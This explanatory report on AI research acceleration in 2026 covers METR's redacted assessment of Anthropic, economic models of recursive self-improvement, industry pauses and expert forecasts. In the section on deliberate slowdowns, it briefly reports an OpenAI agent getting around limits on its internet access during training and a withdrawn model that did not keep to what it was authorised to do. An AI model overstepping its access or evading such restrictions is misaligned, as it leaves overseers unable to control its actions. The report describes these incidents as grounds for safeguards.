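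Staff interviewed by METR gave a more modest account, saying that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than doing it alone. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) has his full statement.

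These findings can all be true if Claude runs many projects of moderate value while people still supply the few ideas that matter most. Anthropic would be well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs the research taste of the best human researchers. But the company could still have doubled its speed, because an assistant that does all the coding and most routine experiments frees the best people to work on those ideas.

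In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. A month later, OpenAI's agents still could not finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so the intern probably depends on a person to step in when it goes wrong. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance the field.

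Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Its model may be less useful for research than Anthropic's, or Google may have set a higher bar for what counts as significant. No outside group has published a comparable study of Google or OpenAI, so it is unclear how far METR's twofold estimate, which describes one company, applies to them.

### What outsiders can infer from a redacted report

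Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

This is a reasonable argument for withholding techniques, but withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, as METR admits. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that readers got the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have accepted the redactions if the alternative was no report at all, but he wants Congress to see the full version and supports a subpoena to get it.

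METR's staff had thought a large acceleration in AI progress would be surprising, since discoveries get harder and progress depends heavily on computing power. After 11 weeks with the data, most of those on the project concluded that the pace of progress had about doubled. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. When people who expected little acceleration report a lot after seeing private evidence, outsiders can infer that the evidence was probably fairly strong.

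Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions supports the same inference. A company that wants to keep rivals from catching up will mostly hide what works, so the missing pages probably contain more evidence for acceleration than against it. But some of the team still disagreed, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its staff also spent those weeks working closely with people who believe AI is speeding up their research, and Anthropic decided which data were too sensitive to share.

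The redactions matter more for METR's conclusion about the future. METR saw no evidence that limits on data, algorithms, or compute for training and experiments would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis, so outside readers can't tell whether METR ruled out each limit or only found no evidence of it. The finding is therefore modest evidence that progress will continue at the present rate until late 2027, and weaker evidence that it will speed up again.

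### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. Cotra describes a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

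METR (2026) found that the early evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about risks from automated R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought showed very little, because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public.

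In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its models were now reaching the top of its most concrete tests. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version that METR read was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

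METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because the uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the public wording implied that Anthropic knew which side of the threshold it was on.

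Anthropic has since changed its position. Before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

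A statement to investors has some weight as evidence, since a false one can have legal consequences. But it isn't independent, and a company about to sell shares could benefit from saying that its research is speeding up. The statement also commits Anthropic to costly precautions and makes regulation more likely, so Anthropic also has reasons not to make it.

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also announced two measures with the essay. Anthropic has postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making AI more capable.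 Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check either measure. Even if Anthropic keeps to both, they should slow its research only slightly, because its staff can keep using the previous model during the 14 days.

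## Models of whether progress will speed up or stall

The pace of progress may not keep rising after it has doubled. AI that speeds up research brings the next improvement sooner, but improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) adapt a standard economic model of innovation to work out which effect is stronger. The paper is dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR's report on Anthropic, though the paper's lead author works at METR.

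### The research equation

In its simplest form, the model is

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β.

A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and at λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size improves the software half as fast each time A doubles.

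Progress therefore slows if research effort (R) stays constant. For progress to stay steady, R must grow β/λ times as fast as A, and industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts λ/β at about 1.

When AI does research, R depends on A. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. If a 1% rise in A raises research effort by φ%, then R is proportional to A^φ, and the equation becomes

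growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφ − β).

Progress speeds up if the exponent is positive, which means that

(λ/β) × φ > 1.

If this value is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, even with no more people or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows even if AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but in this model it might not, because the value could be below 1.

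Suppose φ = 1 and λ = 0.6. If β is 0.3, the product is 2 and each doubling of A takes 19% less time than the one before. If β is 0.9, the product is 0.67 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months if β = 0.3 | Months if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| All five | 20.7 | 47.5 |

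At a steady pace, the five doublings would take 30 months. With β = 0.3, the doubling times shrink so fast that A would be infinite after 32 months, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from August, shows that this kind of growth requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements, and that takes time however good its researchers are. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of improvements.

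### Experiments that labour cannot replace

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might be waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

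Economists represent this with a production function that limits how far one input can replace another:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ).

L is research labour, by people and AI together, and E is computing power for experiments, both measured relative to today; a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour can replace experiments. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes L^a × E^(1−a). Setting a = 0.5 gives Cotra's assumption that discovery depends on the square root of each input. If ρ is negative, R can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × E, however much labour the company adds.

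The table gives the rise in research effort when a = 0.5 and the computing power for experiments does not change.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 16x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

A strong bottleneck (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5) would end the acceleration almost as soon as it began. At σ = 0.8, the company would notice little difference at first, but going from 10 to 100 times the labour would only double its research effort. An attempt to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

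Davidson (2026) replies in a 12 November post, *Updates from METR report*, that extra labour has already brought a speed-up of about 2x without a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck. METR's central estimate, if right, supports him. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and software normally supplies half of that progress, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast, which is above the 2x limit in the bottom row. At the low end of METR's range, however, AI makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast, which is consistent with every row.

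Davidson doesn't think this settles the matter. He thinks bottlenecks are most plausible later on, and recent experience provides little evidence about those. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, so companies could not find or use them without more chips.

Another reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If AI could learn as much from one experiment as people now learn from four, the effect would be the same as having four times as many chips, and every limit in the table would rise fourfold. This makes research taste very important, but the agents in Kirgis's trial did not have enough of it.

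### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The AI Futures Project's model also covers how AI takes over research. AI automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself with less and less human help. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method they preferred, which extrapolates coding uplift (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

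An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the forecast assumes that the excess over 1x grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

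Changing any of the three numbers moves the date a lot. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, brings it forward to November 2027. If uplift was already 10x in November 2026, as Cotra estimates, only 1.1 doublings remained and the date is about April 2027. Nobody has measured uplift well enough to choose between these starting points.

The group's update of 10 November relies mainly on METR's report from five days earlier. The group derives a 1.7x speed-up due to AI from METR's central figures (2x overall, 1.2x without AI's contribution). Lifland and colleagues say this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which implies that the scenario reaches the same speed-up in about April 2027. This comparison covers only one measure, and in August they had judged that events overall were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

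They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR | Does it include further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 | No |
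| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Only as far as the trend already reflects it |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | Yes |

The methods are less independent than the number of rows suggests. Most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so an error in either would shift several dates together. Still, the first method shows that SAR in 2027 doesn't require an explosion, since it reaches that date by assuming that the recent pace continues.

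For the last method, the group ran its model many times with different assumptions, threw out the runs that did not match METR's estimate, and looked at when the remaining runs reached SAR. Very few runs matched. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive of the three authors' sets, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November.

A result this unlikely under the model might mean that the unusual runs were right, that the model was wrong, or that METR's estimate was too high. Treating 1.7x as exact ignores the last possibility. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date for SAR moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than in most of the runs that passed the first filter. The group looked for faults in its model but reached no firm conclusion. Overall, it forecasts that SAR will probably arrive some time in 2027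 and gives little weight to February.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measured acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. If the total is 1.4x and AI still accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI's effect is 1.3x rather than 1.7x. That would be much less surprising given the group's August model.

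Research taste is the other important input. In the median run that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That may be too high, since OpenAI's staff still trusted their own choice of research directions more than AI's. If so, the model's dates for SAR are too early.

The group's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 depends on when SAR arrives and how quickly TED-AI follows. A forecaster who gave SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, and expected TED-AI by the end of that year in two thirds of those cases, would put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at about 47%. An SAR that arrived in February would have ten months to produce TED-AI, compared with less than three for one that arrived in October. In August the group had already lengthened this step by making its model train a new AI before using better software.

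These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. On that assumption, 35–65% seems somewhat high, because it requires METR's central estimate to be about right, research taste to improve quickly and the last step to be short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of even SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the terms in the condition (λ/β) × φ > 1. With λ/β at about 1, φ has to exceed 1. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that one point corresponds to a roughly 15% rise in software efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point also raises research effort by at least that much.

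The estimate of the actual figure uses the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. It assumes that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and that capability had since risen by 16 points. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The product in the condition is therefore about 0.6, so the loop was not sustaining itself.

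The authors thought the fourfold uplift was very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure even lower. But they also thought the gain per point was rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's November report does not by itself reverse the result. If AI makes software improve 2.4 times as fast, and the rate of discovery is proportional to research effort, then AI has multiplied that effort by 2.4. Spread over 16 points, that is an increase of less than 6% per point. If discovery rises only with the square root of effort, the increase is about 12% per point, still short of 15%.

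The latest models could be above the threshold even if the average is below it. Anthropic's staff reported twice as much uplift from their newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but if these measured research effort accurately and the two models were less than five points apart, the gain would exceed 15% per point.

In September, also before METR's report, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues found a far smaller shortfall, which a loop 1.7 times as strong would close. The difference suggests how little anyone knows about the loop's strength. Naam remained sceptical after METR's report, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he named the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts among those that real-world data contradict. He used little evidence from Anthropic because it had not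 published data on real work as detailed as OpenAI's, so his argument is least tested against the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

Cunningham's result and the AI Futures forecast can both be right. The condition for a self-sustaining loop holds chips and staff constant, but in practice companies keep adding both. With these additions, AI could reach SAR in 2027 even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. Davidson makes a similar distinction. Because of METR's report, he greatly shortened his estimate of how long AI will take to automate research, but only moderately raised his expectation of an explosion afterwards.

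A weak loop would matter more for TED-AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that other work requires. AI might improve rapidly at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, but much more slowly at running a film studio or negotiating a treaty. The narrow loop could even sustain itself while broad progress lagged, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that improved the broad abilities too.

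Even the narrow acceleration might be brief. If AI improves one part of the training process but not another, the unimproved part eventually accounts for most of the training cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs chips at 50% of their maximum speed can become at most twice as efficient.

### Chips, power, money and data

Growth in computing power accounts for a large part of past progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. By their conversion, that growth adds about 10 ECI points a year, and a yearly tripling of software efficiency adds about 7. The total of 17 is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch measured, which lends these figures some support.

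If training compute grew 2-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, it would add only 4.5 points a year, and total progress would fall from 17 points to less than 12. Software efficiency would have to grow 6.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold to make up the difference. On the same logarithmic scale, that is 1.75 times the old rate, and METR's central estimate implies that AI has already brought a larger increase at Anthropic. A chip shortage of this size could therefore cancel much of the acceleration without slowing progress below its old pace, unless it also severely limited experiments.

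Growth in training compute will probably slow eventually. The world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if the largest training runs grow faster, they take up a rising share of the chips. AI agents that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

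Data centres need electricity and local consent as well as chips. In the US, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist. Projects worth $85 billion had fallen through in three years. Since large data centres take a long time to build, these losses probably matter more for 2028 and later than for 2027. METR tentatively found no significant limit at Anthropic within 12 months, which is consistent with that.

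So far, AI companies have had more and more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue had been rising about 10-fold a year, compared with 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI. Todd is most uncertain about whether Anthropic can keep up that rate now that it is so large.

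Revenue creates a second feedback loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys chips for the next ones. In Cunningham's model, the strengths of the loops add up, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4 to make the acceleration self-sustaining. They work more slowly because a company has to sell its product and then obtain the chips. AI companies still depend heavily on investors, whose expectations can change faster than sales. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions a sharp market fall in November.

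A lack of data could limit AI's broad abilities more than its ability to do research. Developers can filter their existing text better, but most of that gain comes only once. For mathematics and programming, they can create new tasks with automatic checks, and AI can help write the tasks. It is much harder to create thousands of realistic examples of a career in politics, or to score each one.

### Slowing down on purpose

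Companies have also begun to pause some of their own work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models meant for release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause did not delay releases for long, since OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by 26 November.

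Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI also withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. The model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Withdrawing a model delays customers' access but affects the pace of research much less, since the company can still learn from the trained model. An unreliable model may also be less useful for research, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to fix the problem before going faster.

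The broader campaign began on 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. At the end of September, the White House and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that allowed AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. METR was examining Anthropic throughout this period and found no slowdown.

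METR's report led to stronger demands. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thought METR's redacted report "is missing too much". The article adds that most people even in the AI safety community expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

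A slowdown would also need a way to check how fast each company is moving. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI published data on how its pre-training had improved, measured by perplexity, and proposed using the same measure to pace the industry. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely options, and lower is better. Perplexity would be easy to track but would not capture much of the progress from reinforcement learning, so a company could meet a limit on it and still make its agents much more capable.

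The steps taken by the end of November are small compared with the acceleration they are meant to control. If AI makes a company's progress 1.7 times as fast, the company would have to stop work for about five months a year to return to its old pace. OpenAI's two-week pause in August affected only part of its training. Anthropic has postponed its next pre-training run, which delays one stage of one model by about two months, but its researchers are continuing other work.

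A two-month delay could still decide whether a forecast with a fixed deadline comes true. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached SAR in September 2027, a full two-month delay would push that to November and leave almost no time to reach TED-AI before 2028. Other companies could get there first unless they slowed down too.

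## What experts, forecasters and insiders predict, and how past predictions fared

Models of AI progress leave out whatever their makers cannot put into an equation, such as another pause at OpenAI or a new training method. Human forecasters can allow for such things, but only by judgement. Many forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, but their definitions differ widely.

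### Forecasts from one year to several decades

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. More than 1,000 of them answered in December 2024, according to Todd. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 survey, little more than a year earlier, had put that date at 2047.

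The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%).

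Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. The two median forecasts on its question list of 26 July 2026 were four years apart.

Individuals mostly publish their forecasts in interviews, lectures and blogs. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto and a long interview in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the interview at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, discusses his own forecast in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, set out his views in June in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his probabilities in May, according to The Decoder.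 He also lectured at Oxford that month on recursive self-improvement by 2028, and softanimalsiyer (2026) describes the lecture in *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*.

Others expect a longer wait. The philosopher Toby Ord explained his view in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his in another interview with Patel. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists a forecast by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the title claim of Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) in the piece itself.

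| Who | Date | Milestone | Conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | No slowdown | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
| Ajeya Cotra | November 2026 | "Extreme superintelligence" | Taking some of the evidence at face value | Within a year, though she calls this reading naive |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
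| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | No slowdown, for the 2028 date | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprised if nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | None stated | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 (median) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |
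| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", which must also assemble a complicated model car | None | October 2032 (median) |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | None stated | 90% within ten years, possibly much sooner |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | None stated | Likely a decade away |
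| Andrej Karpathy | — | AGI | None stated | About a decade away |
| Yann LeCun | — | Human-level AI | Needs something other than language models | About a decade away |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
| FRI's panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians) |
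| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | — | Not yet reached |

### Why Christiano expects it soon

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He has since told Patel that he is happy with much of what he has written about AI, but that progress has been far faster than he expected. His newer estimate of one in three within a year may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but it is a very large revision.

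He changed his mind partly because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and partly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months. He said the data behind that estimate deserved little confidence.

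Christiano argues that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the whole previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning saw the same jump. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he reasons that machine learning is a lot like mathematics and that AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power.

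Those differences weaken the comparison because testing an idea for training a better model costs far more than running a proof checker. October's results also included hundreds of new manuscripts, and mathematicians will need time to judge how many matter.

More relevant to experts' work is Christiano's figure that AI now acceptably completes about 40% of the projects in the Center for AI Safety's freelance test, up from less than 2% a year earlier. The test is almost certainly the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent scored 2.5% when it launched in October 2025. Christiano described the projects as taking about ten hours, while the published average was 29 hours, but both could be right if a few very long projects raise the average.

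Going from 2.5% to 40% multiplies the odds of success by 26. If the odds rose by the same factor again, AI would complete about 95% of the projects by late 2027. The 40% figure comes from one speaker's lecture, the freelancers are competent professionals rather than the best in their fields, and the projects come with the client's instructions already written. Even so, AI's low success rate on whole freelance projects had been among the best evidence that it was far from doing experts' work, and that evidence is now much weaker.

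Christiano sees no sign that progress will slow in the next four years. He said that if the period since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. That would fit eight years' worth of past progress into four, double the past pace. His forecast points to about 2030, so superintelligence within a year would need a much larger speed-up.

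Christiano expects that speed-up to come from fully automating AI research. Six months of automated research could then produce more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that in September he thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. His forecast for the next year depends on full automation arriving early in that range.

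It also depends heavily on evidence from one company. Mother Jones reports that in November OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs far more, and better, concrete evidence.

### Other reasons to expect it soon

Amodei's main doubt is about work whose results are hard to verify. When Patel pressed him on this in February, he replied that training on checkable tasks also improves models at other tasks, and that even without this effect AI would master everything checkable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees but expects the improvement on other tasks to be smaller. The freelance scores give Amodei some support, because human evaluators judge those projects. But his 90% estimate covers ten years, so it doesn't imply much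 about 2028.

Alexander thinks AI is already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, in the sense that it can answer questions in quantum physics. But he thinks it still gets confused, takes too little initiative, lacks awareness of its situation and makes things up. He extrapolates from METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will reach human level, and his impression is that the faults that are harder to measure are shrinking about as fast. Nobody has a good test of that impression, but the agents in Kirgis's trial dropped promising ideas after a day, which is a reason to doubt it.

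### Why others expect a longer wait

Ord argues for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years instead of centering it on one date. He warns against trusting a model because it seems impressive, and he thinks AI self-improvement might not work at all. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing on AI and computing power (2026), he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". That fits the concern about how much further developers can expand reinforcement learning, though METR tentatively saw no significant limit at Anthropic over the next 12 months.

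The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defended the view of AI as a "normal technology" in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). On this view AI, like electricity or the internet, changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. He said recursive self-improvement did not worry him, but that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A lasting doubling of the pace of research could be the start of one, and METR reported its estimate four months after he spoke. His argument is mainly about AI's effects, and AI could match top experts in 2028 but still take another ten or twenty years to change most workplaces.

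LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, extending present trends will not bring AI to expert level in whole jobs, and the date depends on when somebody finds a different method. His claim is hard to test because developers keep adding reinforcement learning, tools and memory to language models, and it isn't obvious when the result would stop counting as a language model.

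Alexander, who gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, explains why it might come much later. Improving AI could get harder as it nears the level of top experts, because they have produced less of the text that models learn from. Models might also need to keep learning on the job, and notes stored in a file may be a poor substitute. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

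Models improved at mathematics even though very few proofs by the world's best mathematicians exist, which is evidence against the worry that scarce examples will hold AI back. The worry is more serious for work that nobody can check automatically.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) also includes evidence that AGI could take longer. AI still struggles to run a business, which combines much of what tests leave out, and letting models reason longer at run time has helped less than people believed.

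### Why the answers differ by decades

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different milestones. Mowshowitz could be right that an SAR is close to an even chance in 2027, and the FRI panel could still be right that AI won't beat strong professionals in every desk job until about 2050. For that to happen, AI would have to automate its own research and then take more than 20 years to master everything else, which is possible only if self-improvement does very little for its abilities outside AI research. Metaculus's later date is easier to explain, because the stronger milestone requires a robot as well as intellectual ability.

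Patel predicts almost the same milestone as Anthropic's Lin, but puts it at 2030, about two years later. Two people who follow AI closely and mean the same thing can therefore disagree about whether the claim holds "within a year or two" even when their forecasts are close.

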